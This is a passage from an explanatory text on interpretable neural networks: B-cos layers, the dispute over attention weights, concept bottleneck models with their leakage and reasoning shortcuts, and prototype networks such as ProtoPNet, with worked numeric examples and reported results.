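Unlike an ordinary unit, a B-cos unit can't increase its output simply by having larger weights. Its output never exceeds ‖*x*‖, and it reaches that limit only when *w* points in the same direction as *x*. Training rewards a high score for the correct class, so it turns the weights in every layer towards patterns found in images of that class. As a result, the weights behind a class score often look like the object when displayed as a picture.

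The exact explanation comes from rewriting the unit's output as an ordinary weighted sum, with weights |cos(*x*, *w*)|^(B−1) *w*. Suppose that *x* = (3, 4), which has length 5, and that the first layer has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosines are 0.6 and 0.8, so with B = 2 their outputs are 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 and 5 × 0.64 = 3.2. The rescaled weights, (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), give the same outputs. A unit in the second layer has weights (0.6, 0.8). Its cosine with (1.8, 3.2) is 0.991, so its rescaled weights are (0.595, 0.793). Multiplying through both layers gives the output and each input's contribution to it:

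0.595 × 0.6 × 3 + 0.793 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.07 + 2.54 = 3.61

Any number of layers combine into a single matrix *W*(*x*) in this way. The designers remove the biases because each would add a constant that can't be attributed to any input. They can also leave out ReLU, since the cosines already make the network non-linear.

These contributions are exact for the given input, but they don't predict the effect of changing it. The first unit above gives *x*₂ a weight of 0, but raising *x*₂ from 4 to 5 cuts the unit's output from 1.80 to 1.54 because the change turns *x* away from *w*.

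### Localisation and accuracy on images

To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues joined photographs of different classes into a grid. For each class, they measured what share of the positive contributions to its score came from the photograph of that class. Evenly spread contributions would score 11% on the 3 × 3 grids used for convolutional networks and 25% on the 2 × 2 grids used for vision transformers. The table compares B-cos networks with ordinary versions explained by Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method that adds up the output's slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one. Accuracy is on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

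| Network | B-cos accuracy | Difference from ordinary version (points) | Localisation, B-cos | Localisation, ordinary version with Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 90.2% | 26.9% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.6% | −2.0 | 91.2% | 27.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5% | −5.0 | 69.6% | 23.1% |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 60.0% | −10.3 | 69.8% | 39.8% |
| Vision transformer, base | 74.4% | −0.9 | 74.6% | 42.1% |
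| Vision transformer, base, with four convolutional layers first | 77.1% | +0.3 | 86.5% | 42.0% |

Most of these networks lose little accuracy, but the smallest transformer loses a lot. Much of the loss seems to come from removing the biases. When the researchers also trained the ordinary convolutional networks without biases, most of them no longer beat their B-cos versions, and the B-cos ResNet-50 was 2.4 points more accurate than the ordinary one. The researchers note that ConvNeXt's training procedure had been tuned for the ordinary version.

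Integrated Gradients scored 57.5% when applied to the B-cos ResNet-50 itself. So about half of the improvement comes from the network being easier to explain, and the rest from using its exact weights. But the test uses only photographs that the network classified correctly and with high confidence, and it can't measure whether the contributions pick out the right details within a photograph.

An exact explanation can also be unhelpful. Some B-cos networks learned to use the edges of the image to raise the score of every class, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The explanation maps accurately highlighted the edges of every photograph, so readers could learn little about the object from them. Changing the training target for wrong classes from a strongly negative score to zero solved the problem.

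Designers also have to choose B. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 1.25 to 2.5 improved localisation but reduced accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%. In the 2022 version, B-cos layers increased training and running time by up to 60%. Other designs can use these layers too, as *COMIX* (2025) does in a prototype-based network.

### B-cos language models

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) trained B-cos versions of BERT and two similar language models to classify text. With B = 1.5, the BERT version was about 1 point less accurate than ordinary BERT at identifying news topics and hate speech, and 4.2 points less accurate at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

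To score the explanations, the researchers masked the words with the largest contributions and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On film reviews, it fell by an average of 75 points for the B-cos explanations and 58 for the best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT. But these are different models, and one may be more sensitive to missing words. When the researchers applied the post-hoc methods to the B-cos model instead, the best of them came within 5 points of the B-cos explanations on film reviews and 6 on news, but was 15 behind on hate speech. In a version of the grid test that used joined texts, the best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT scored slightly higher than B-cos on film reviews (71.3% against 70.3%).

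Five raters, all graduate students in computing or linguistics, found the B-cos explanations easier to understand and agreed with them more. Their ratings are evidence that the explanations are plausible to people, but they don't measure faithfulness, which is whether the explanations accurately reflect how the network computed its output.

A high B concentrates the contributions on a few words, which can strengthen misleading shortcuts. In the hate speech data, 49% of the test examples containing the word "black" had a positive label. Ordinary BERT gave that label to 53% of them, while the B-cos model gave it to 57% with B = 1.5 and 74% with B = 2.5. Wang and colleagues argue that the explanations make such shortcuts easier to spot. They tested only text classifiers, so it is unclear how well the method works for models that generate text.

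### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are harder to judge. Many text classifiers of the late 2010s first turned each word into a list of numbers, *h*ₜ, using a network that reads the text in both directions. They then gave each word a positive weight, *α*ₜ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and based the prediction on the weighted sum:

*α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*h*ₙ

The model uses the attention weights to compute its output, and researchers often displayed them as a heat map of the words that mattered. But each weight *α*ₜ multiplies the hidden state *h*ₜ, not the word itself, and *h*ₜ can contain information from every other word in the text.

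Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of deleting it. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between attention weights and the effect of deletion was only about 0.3 on film reviews and about 0.1 on telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Agreement was much higher when the network processed each word separately before applying attention, which suggests that the low agreement came mainly from mixing information between words before that step.

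Jain and Wallace also reasoned that changing the attention weights should change the prediction. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same output, and randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. Gao and colleagues' criterion requires that changing the readable part changes the output, and here it barely did. Detecting diabetes in hospital notes was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, moving attention to other words did change the prediction, probably because it depended on a few telling words.

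Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the substituted weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text and inserted them into a trained network, whose other parts had learned to work with the original weights. Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

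They first forced the network to weight all words equally. This hardly changed performance on two news tasks, so the learned attention there affected the results too little to be worth explaining. On the diabetes task, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Next, they trained complete rival models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, one rival scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, with attention almost as different as their measure allows. On diabetes, a similar difference in attention reduced the score to 0.690. Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word on its own. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with a rival's weights. The original weights also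 did much better than the rival's on two of the other three datasets.

The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't establish that the original network relied on those words, because the simpler model is a different model. The rival models don't settle the question either, because each model's attention could still be faithful to that model, as with the curves of rival additive models. The strongest evidence against attention as an explanation is that it agrees only weakly with the effect of deleting words, a finding Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute. Attention weights show exactly how a network combined its internal features, but they are a poor guide to the influence of individual words once each feature mixes information from several words.

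*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the rival-model method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed to produce different attention weights. This doesn't prove that no such weights exist, but it is consistent with Wiegreffe and Pinter's earlier suspicion that two-way classification makes them unusually easy to find because it reduces a whole text to one number.

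Böhle and colleagues treat attention as only one part of the explanation. An attention layer is linear when its attention weights are held at their values for a given input, so it can be multiplied together with the other layers to form *W*(*x*). Attention rollout, a method that combines only the attention weights of all layers, scored 25% on the 2 × 2 grids, no better than an even spread, because it produces the same map for every class. The full weights of the base B-cos transformer scored 74.6%. They still don't explain the output quite completely, because the transformer adds numbers that mark the position of each part of the image, and the effect of those numbers can't be attributed to any pixel.

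## Concept bottleneck models

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose its concepts before training, whereas a self-explaining network learns its own features, which people must then interpret. The designers label the training examples with the chosen concepts, and training pushes one internal number towards each label. Versions of this idea date from at least 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed how to turn any standard network into a competitive concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty for wrong concept scores.

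### From concept scores to a prediction

The model consists of two functions, one after the other:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*)

*ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

The hats distinguish the network's predictions from the true labels, *c* and *y*. The function *g* consists of the backbone and the encoding map, and *f* is the composition map. Because *f* receives only the concept scores, a photograph can affect the answer only through them. For each yes-or-no concept, *g* first computes a logit, which can be any real number, and the logistic function turns it into a score between 0 and 1.

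Suppose that a network has to tell a yellow-billed cuckoo from a black-billed one. For one photograph, it scores "yellow bill" at 0.7, "brown back" at 0.9 and "large white tail spots" at 0.4. A linear composition map adds up a total for each species:

Yellow-billed: 3 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 = 3.8

Black-billed: 3 − 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.9 = 2.5

These totals give the yellow-billed cuckoo a probability of 79%. A birdwatcher can see that the bill is black and only looks yellow in the evening light, so they set that score to 0:

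Yellow-billed: 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.7

Black-billed: 3 + 1 × 0.9 = 3.9

The model's answer changes to the black-billed cuckoo, with a probability of 90%, without any retraining. Koh and colleagues point out that a correction like this changes a number in the model and does not show what causes what in the world. Correcting a swelling score, for example, could improve a prediction of arthritis even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

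### Three ways to train the two parts

| Training | What the training program minimises |
|---|---|
| Independent | The concept error of *g*(*x*) and, separately, the answer error of *f*(*c*) |
| Sequential | The concept error of *g*(*x*) first, then the answer error of *f*(*g*(*x*)) with *g* fixed |
| Joint | The answer error of *f*(*g*(*x*)) plus *λ* times the concept error of *g*(*x*), both at once |

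In independent training, *f* learns from the true concepts, although it receives predicted ones in use. Sequential training lets *f* adapt to *g*'s errors. In joint training, *g* can also adjust its concept predictions to improve the final prediction, and a smaller *λ* allows larger adjustments.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

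| Training | Knee x-rays: root-mean-square error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the x-rays, where the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On birds, it raised error by 2 to 7 points. Its concept scores on birds were wrong about 3% of the time, compared with 9% when the researchers used a linear model, fitted afterwards, to read the same concepts from the ordinary network. On the x-rays, a linear model fitted to a self-explaining network also predicted the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck did.

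The researchers then simulated an expert who corrects the scores. On the x-rays, replacing two of the ten scores with a radiologist's values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results once all ten were correct, because its *f* was trained on true values. But in a joint model with *λ* set too low, supplying the true concepts slightly increased the error, because the model's scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

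Corrections helped on birds too, but Koh and colleagues warn that these results are optimistic. The original bird labels were noisy, so they replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. The simulated expert therefore never made a mistake, and each species had a fixed pattern of concepts that partly served as a code for the species.

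In a further test, each species appeared on its own kind of background during training, and the backgrounds were shuffled for testing. The ordinary network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so the bottleneck model is trained on "black wings" against many backgrounds and is less likely to rely on any one of them. Its concept error rate still rose from about 3% to 7%.

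### Results since 2020

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, 2 from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Over 80% deal only with images. Work on tables is rarer, perhaps because the columns often have names already, but one approach treats groups of correlated columns as concepts. The survey found no standard way to evaluate the models. Many papers report accuracy without allowing for the number of concepts, which favours lists too long for anyone to inspect. User studies are scarce, and they tend to test whether the concept names make sense rather than whether people can do anything useful with the explanations.

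Much of the recent work tries to get more out of each correction. In the original design, learning that a bird has a black crown leaves the score for "black throat" where it was, even though the two usually go together. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, adds a set of learned profiles, each a typical combination of concepts. Say that the network considers a dark profile and a pale profile equally likely. A dark bird has a black crown with probability 0.9 and a black throat with probability 0.9, and for a pale bird both figures are 0.1. The score for "black throat" is then 0.5. When a user confirms the black crown, Bayes' rule raises the dark profile's probability to 0.9, and the score for "black throat" becomes:

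0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Before any corrections, Park's model identified 72.4% of birds correctly, compared with 67.3% for a standard bottleneck that passes on only yes-or-no concepts. After five corrections, starting with the concepts the model was least sure of, Park's model reached 96.9% and the standard bottleneck reached 76.8%. An earlier design that also links the concepts reached 87.5%. Park used a different backbone from Koh and colleagues, so these figures don't show whether accuracy has improved or declined since 2020.

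The jump to 96.9% is probably due largely to the bird labels, which Park prepared in the same way as Koh and colleagues. If every species has a fixed code, five yes-or-no answers can separate up to 32 groups of species. The benefit was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the labels don't come from a vote within each class. Accuracy there, averaged over the whole sequence of corrections, was 84.5% with profiles and 81.9% with the yes-or-no bottleneck. On synthetic tabular data, the averages were 76.9% and 70.8%.

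### How a score can carry the answer

Corrections and explanations both depend on a score meaning what its name says. For example, a network might have to separate crows from ravens using the concept "black wings", which is true of both. Training might produce scores of 0.83 for crows and 0.81 for ravens. A reader would take both as a yes, and the concept accuracy would be perfect. But the composition map can compute 1,000 × (score − 0.82), which is +10 for a crow and −10 for a raven, and so classify nearly every bird correctly. The explanation for classifying a bird as a crow would be that it has black wings, even though ravens have them too.

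This is leakage, and it also makes corrections unreliable. If a user confirms that a raven's wings are black by setting the score to exactly 1, the formula gives +180 and the answer changes to crow.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the composition map would remove the difference between 0.83 and 0.81. Researchers call rounded scores hard concepts and unrounded ones soft concepts. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as what the soft scores add once the hard concepts are known:

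leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

*H* is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, measured in bits. If crows and ravens are equally common, knowing that the wings are black leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the soft score as well leaves none, so 1 bit has leaked.

Several experiments have found leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), used the concepts "4" and "5" to predict whether handwritten digits were odd or even, in a dataset that contained no 4s or 5s. Neither concept was ever present, yet the soft scores helped to predict the answer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that leakage occurs when the scores are left soft, even in a dataset built so that the concept labels carry no information about the answer. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, in *Do Concept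 Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), applied Integrated Gradients to the x-ray and bird models and found that accurate concept scores did not always depend on the relevant part of the image. This evidence is less direct because it relies on a post-hoc method.

### Repairs, and a case for keeping some leakage

Independent training removes the incentive to leak because *f* is not trained on the soft scores. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, it increased the error from 19.9% to 24.0%. Hard concepts increased the error less in Park's comparison, by 0.3 points on birds, which is within the variation between runs, and by 1.3 points on CIFAR-100.

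Hard concepts don't eliminate leakage, however. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about simple images than the researchers expected. Eight yes-or-no concepts are enough to give each of 200 species its own code. Training the scores to be uncorrelated doesn't fully prevent leakage either, because one score can still carry information about several concepts.

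Park tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. The shuffled labels keep their usual combinations but no longer describe the images they are paired with, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. Park concludes that the model with profiles, which uses hard concepts, doesn't leak.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) questions whether removing leakage is the right goal. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list can't be accurate. With only 22 bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed units, a kind of residual pathway, identified 73.3%. Correcting the named concepts in such a model often doesn't change its answer, because the unnamed units can carry the whole answer.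 Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a training penalty for the error that remains in the answer after all the named concepts have been set to their true values. With this penalty, corrections improved the answers again.

The model also seemed to use its concepts sensibly. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five units with the largest weights for each species. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, and without the penalty the overlap was 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation of an accurate model is more useful than an explanation of an inaccurate model, and that the latter explanation is also partial if concepts are missing.

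That seems right for someone who mainly wants to correct the model, but less convincing for someone who wants to know why it chose a species. The 26 extra points of accuracy come from information that the 22 names don't describe, and 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Even perfectly hard concepts can have the wrong meaning. Suppose that *c*₁ is "the left lamp is on", *c*₂ is "the right lamp is on", and the answer is whether exactly one lamp is on. Logicians write this as *y* = *c*₁ XOR *c*₂. Flipping both concepts never changes the answer:

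| True concepts | Flipped concepts | Answer for both |
|---|---|---|
| off, off | on, on | no |
| off, on | on, off | yes |
| on, off | off, on | yes |
| on, on | off, off | no |

A network that calls every lit lamp "off" and every dark lamp "on" therefore gets every answer right. If it learns only from the answers, no amount of data will reveal the mistake. Knab and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut: the concepts satisfy the training objective but don't match their names. This can happen even if the composition map is a correct logical rule, as it is here. A reasoning shortcut differs from leakage because the scores carry no extra information.

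A correction can expose the problem. When only the left lamp is lit, the flipped network predicts "off, on" for the lamps and correctly outputs yes. If a user corrects the left lamp to "on", the lamp values become "on, on" and the network wrongly outputs no.

Concept labels remove the shortcut, and the number needed depends on the design. If one network receives only the left lamp and another only the right, just two solutions fit all the answers, the true one and the flipped one. If each network scores all lit lamps alike, a single labelled lamp rules out the flipped solution. If one network receives both lamps, each of the four situations has two pairs of concepts that give the right answer, which makes 2⁴ = 16 solutions. In one of them, the left lamp is always "off" and the right lamp's score equals the answer. Labelling the left lamp in all four situations leaves only the true solution,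 because the answer then determines the right lamp.

A second task can partly replace labels. If the network must also predict whether both lamps are on, a solution that flips on and off fails when both are off. But neither task depends on which lamp is on the left, so a network that receives both lamps as input could still swap them.

Even when a concept is fully labelled, a model trained on photographs can learn to predict it from something that always appears alongside it, such as the foliage around striped birds. Only training images that show one without the other can separate the two.

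### Concept embeddings

A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers, which gives the composition map more to work with than a single score. As Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, describe it, the network computes one list for the case that concept *i* is present, *ĉ*ᵢ⁺, and another for the case that it is absent, *ĉ*ᵢ⁻. It then mixes them according to the concept's probability, *p*ᵢ:

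*ĉ*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ *ĉ*ᵢ⁺ + (1 − *p*ᵢ) *ĉ*ᵢ⁻

If the two lists are (4, 1) and (−2, 3) and the probability is 0.75, the mixture is (2.5, 1.5). If a user confirms the concept, the probability becomes 1 and the composition map receives (4, 1).

In Park's experiments, using embeddings instead of soft scores raised accuracy from 67.5% to 69.6% on birds and from 39.3% to 42.4% on CIFAR-100. Embeddings also represent the absence of a concept separately. In an ordinary bottleneck, according to Knab and colleagues, a score of zero might mean that the concept is absent, that the evidence for it is weak or that its status is unknown.

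This design has a weakness because people see only the probability, while the composition map receives the whole list. The network computes both lists from the image, so two photographs with the same probability can have different lists that affect the answer differently. Hill and colleagues found that an embedding for "contains vegetables" may also record whether the picture contains onions or carrots, although nobody had labelled these. They make use of this by extracting such sub-concepts and training a new model in which users can correct both the concepts and the sub-concepts. A person still has to look at example images to decide what each sub-concept means.

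*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) strictly defines a bottleneck as a model whose composition map receives only scores between 0 and 1. By this definition, even Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models are embedding models, because they pass on logits. The difference matters because scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 look the same to most readers, while their logits are 6.9 and 9.2.

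Embeddings can also make corrections less effective. Averaged over a full sequence of corrections on birds, accuracy was 87.5% for Park's embedding model and 96.0% for the hard bottleneck. Adding profiles to the embedding model raised that model's average to 99.3%, so the problem isn't inherent in embeddings.

### Concept labels from other models

Labelling thousands of images with a hundred concepts is expensive, and many newer models avoid it. In the label-free method that Park describes, a language model proposes a list of concepts, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, measures how well each image fits each concept. A new layer learns to reproduce these measurements, and a linear map with few non-zero weights combines the concepts into a prediction. This method has produced lists of 143 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 892 for CIFAR-100.

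The scores are then only as good as the model that supplied the labels. When Park corrected 50 randomly chosen concepts on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a label-free model fell from 86.7% to 77.8%, while that of a hard bottleneck rose from 86.8% to 89.3%. The label-free model probably lost accuracy because it relies on small differences between scores, which corrections erase. The "true" values in this test also came from CLIP, so the test doesn't show how the models would respond to a person's corrections.

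Barbiero and colleagues tested whether such models apply even a simple concept consistently. They took an image of a handwritten digit and made a series of copies, each redder than the last. For CLIP, they measured how well each copy matched the word "red". They showed pairs of copies to two other vision-language models, Moondream2 and Qwen2, and asked which was redder, taking the majority of three answers. All three models' rankings differed considerably from the true order. Swapping the positions of the two images sometimes changed Moondream2's and Qwen2's answers, so those answers didn't form a consistent ranking.

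The test shows that a generated label can be unreliable for a property that anyone could check by eye. It covers only one colour and three models, none of them among the strongest now available, so we can't tell from it how common such errors are. Barbiero and colleagues also found that Moondream2's internal features contained the right information. They matched each test image to the most similar of several reference images and recovered the true order perfectly without retraining. But somebody had to sort the reference images by redness first, which is itself a form of concept labelling.

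## Prototype networks

Prototype networks also compare images with stored references, but their designers supply only the class of each training image and don't have to sort or name the references first. An early version stored prototypes of whole images and displayed them with a decoder, an extra network that turns internal features back into a picture. The pictures were unrealistic when the training data were natural photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) solved this problem in *This Looks Like That* with ProtoPNet, which compares parts of images and shows a piece of a real training photograph for each prototype. Rudin was one of its designers.

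### From patches to a prediction

ProtoPNet's backbone turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each a list of at least 128 numbers. The network also stores prototypes, which are lists of the same length. Each class has ten, so a network for the 200 bird species has 2,000. For every prototype, the network computes the squared distance, *d*², to each of the 49 patches and converts it into a similarity:

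similarity = log((*d*² + 1) ÷ (*d*² + *ε*))

The tiny number *ε* keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. The network keeps the highest of the 49 similarities for each prototype, and a linear layer computes a weighted sum of these maxima for each class, using a separate weight for each prototype and class.

Training has three stages:

1. The training program adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. Besides wrong answers, it penalises images that have no patch close to a prototype of their own class, and images with a patch close to a prototype of another class. The final weights stay fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.
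2. It replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from any training image of the same class.
3. It adjusts only the final weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights between a class and other classes' prototypes towards zero.

Until the replacement step, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any picture. The step replaces those numbers with the backbone's exact output for one patch of a known photograph.

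Suppose each patch is described by two numbers, training has produced the prototype (0.40, 0.70) for a wren's head, and the nearest patch in the wren photographs is (0.43, 0.66). This patch becomes the prototype. In a new photograph, the closest patch is (0.53, 0.76), so *d*² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With *ε* = 0.0001, the similarity is 3.93, compared with 3.90 without the replacement. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, replacements this small don't change predictions that were correct and confident.

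The example network has two more prototypes:

| Prototype | Smallest *d*² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Wren, head | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Wren, wing | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Sparrow, head | 0.25 | 1.61 |

If the weights between classes have shrunk to zero, the wren's total is 3.93 + 3.04 = 6.97 and the sparrow's is 1.61, which gives the wren a probability of 99.5%. Deleting the wren's head prototype would reduce the wren's total to 3.04 and its probability to 81%, so the prototypes are part of the computation, as Gao and colleagues' criterion requires.

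Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks on cropped bird photographs, using six backbones. ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 points higher, depending on the backbone. These figures may be optimistic, because Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues found in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) that ProtoPNet's published code used accuracy on the test images to guide training. They also found that the code for several later designs did not set aside separate images for this purpose.

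### What the picture adds to the distance

The design guarantees that each class total is a weighted sum of similarities, and that each similarity depends only on the distance between a stored list and the nearest patch. The user sees two photographs, each with a box drawn on it, under the heading "this looks like that". This suggests that the boxed regions look alike to a person and that the pixels inside the box produced the score. The distance doesn't guarantee either, because it compares outputs of the backbone, which is as opaque here as in a concept bottleneck.

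Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether ProtoPNet's measure of similarity matches human judgement. They altered bird photographs that the network classified correctly, aiming to move a prototype's best match to a different part of the image. They changed the brightness of some pixels by at most 3% of the full range, too little for people to see. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head before the change and the stomach afterwards. In a test on 200 photographs, they moved the best match for at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5% of cases with one backbone and 93% with another.

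Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all neural networks are vulnerable to noise designed to fool them. Such noise rarely occurs by accident, but their other experiment is closer to ordinary use. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen with photographs from different sources. Three networks trained on these photographs classified 80 to 82% of test photographs correctly when the same 100 species were compressed, but only 45 to 50% when no test photographs were compressed. The photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so accuracy on the first 100 must have fallen by more than 60 percentage points.

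The networks had learned to use compression as a clue to the species. For compressed photographs, the explanations showed plausible matches between parts of birds but did not show that compression mattered. The similarities dropped sharply when the researchers showed the networks the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person.

### Pixels outside the box

To draw the box, ProtoPNet arranges a prototype's 49 similarities in a 7 by 7 map, stretches the map to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the highest 5% of values. This assumes that a patch in the top left of the grid describes the top left of the photograph. But each layer of the backbone combines information from neighbouring positions, so a patch can depend on a much larger area. Carmichael and colleagues calculated that in most backbones used for these networks, every patch depends on every pixel.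 In the backbone with the lowest figure, a patch depended on about 70% of the image.

That calculation shows which pixels can affect a score, but not how much they affect it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured the effect by changing only pixels outside the box, in ways chosen to weaken the strongest prototype. They tested ProtoPNet and three of its descendants on bird images. TesNet measures similarity by projecting patches onto the prototypes instead of computing distances, ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, and ProtoTree places prototypes at the branching points of a soft decision tree. The box shift in the table is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them.

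| Network | Fall in similarity | Box shift | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |

If the boxes contained everything that mattered, the similarities would not have changed. These results are close to the worst case, since random changes to the background would probably have less effect. The models' ranking also depends on the measure. ProtoPool's boxes moved the most but it lost the least accuracy, while ProtoTree lost the most accuracy even though its similarities fell by only 6.5%.

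A misplaced box can also make a network look worse than it is. According to *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), stretching the map sometimes puts the box on the background when more faithful methods locate the match on the bird. In one example, deleting the pixels that the stretched map marked as most important had little or no effect on the similarity. One of the more faithful methods, prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), traces the score back through the backbone's layers to the pixels. PRP is a post-hoc method, so the network's design no longer provides the part of the explanation that locates the match.

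### Do people see the resemblance?

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge six prototype networks. The images showed birds, cars, cats, dogs, and wild relatives of cats and dogs. The researchers outlined the exact areas with the highest similarity instead of using boxes.

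In one task, workers judged whether each prototype marked a relevant, recognisable part of its subject. They accepted 95% of TesNet's prototypes, 90% of ProtoTree's and 66% of ProtoPNet's. In another, they saw a prototype next to the region it matched in a new image and judged whether the two were similar. TesNet scored highest, with 43% of its matches judged similar, followed by ProtoPNet with 40%. ProtoPool scored lowest, with 32%. These figures may be slightly low because workers saw two pairs at a time and could choose one, both or neither, so a worker who chose only the closer pair was counted as rejecting the other. Even so, workers did not see most of these networks' matches as similar.

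Workers were nevertheless good at predicting the networks' decisions. Given the ten strongest prototypes for an image, they guessed the predicted class correctly in 96% of cases for ProtoPNet and 93% for TesNet, but only 49% for ProtoPool. This measures simulatability, but the task was easier than it sounds because each prototype came with its class number and a confidence level. A worker could often find the answer without looking at the pictures, by checking which class number appeared most often near the top. The researchers also left out images for which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the network's decision. The result shows that people can follow the final sum for a short list, as expected, but not that they understand why the similarities are high.

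### Fewer prototypes

Two thousand prototypes are too many for a person to read, and in the original ProtoPNet all of them can affect every class. One remedy is to share prototypes between classes. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes after training, while ProtoPool learns to share them from the start. In ProtoPool, each class has several slots, each of which starts as a mixture of all the prototypes in a common pool. Training concentrates the mixture on one prototype, much as it narrows each unit in a logic-gate network to one operation. With this method, a network for 200 bird species needs only about 200 prototypes.

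ProtoPool also subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the whole image from its highest similarity. If the highest is 3.0 and the average is 2.8, the prototype contributes only 0.2, because it matches most of the image almost equally well, as a patch of sky might. If the average is instead 0.5, it contributes 2.5.

A smaller pool of prototypes doesn't necessarily make individual decisions simpler. When Davoodi and colleagues kept only the ten strongest prototypes for each bird photograph, ProtoPool made the same decision as before in 12% of cases, rising to 39% when they kept 100 of its 202 prototypes. Carmichael and colleagues instead shorten explanations by keeping ten separate prototypes for each class and adding up their similarities, with no weights or connections to other classes. By their count, this reduces the explanation of a class total from 4,000 numbers to 10.

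### Closer to human similarity

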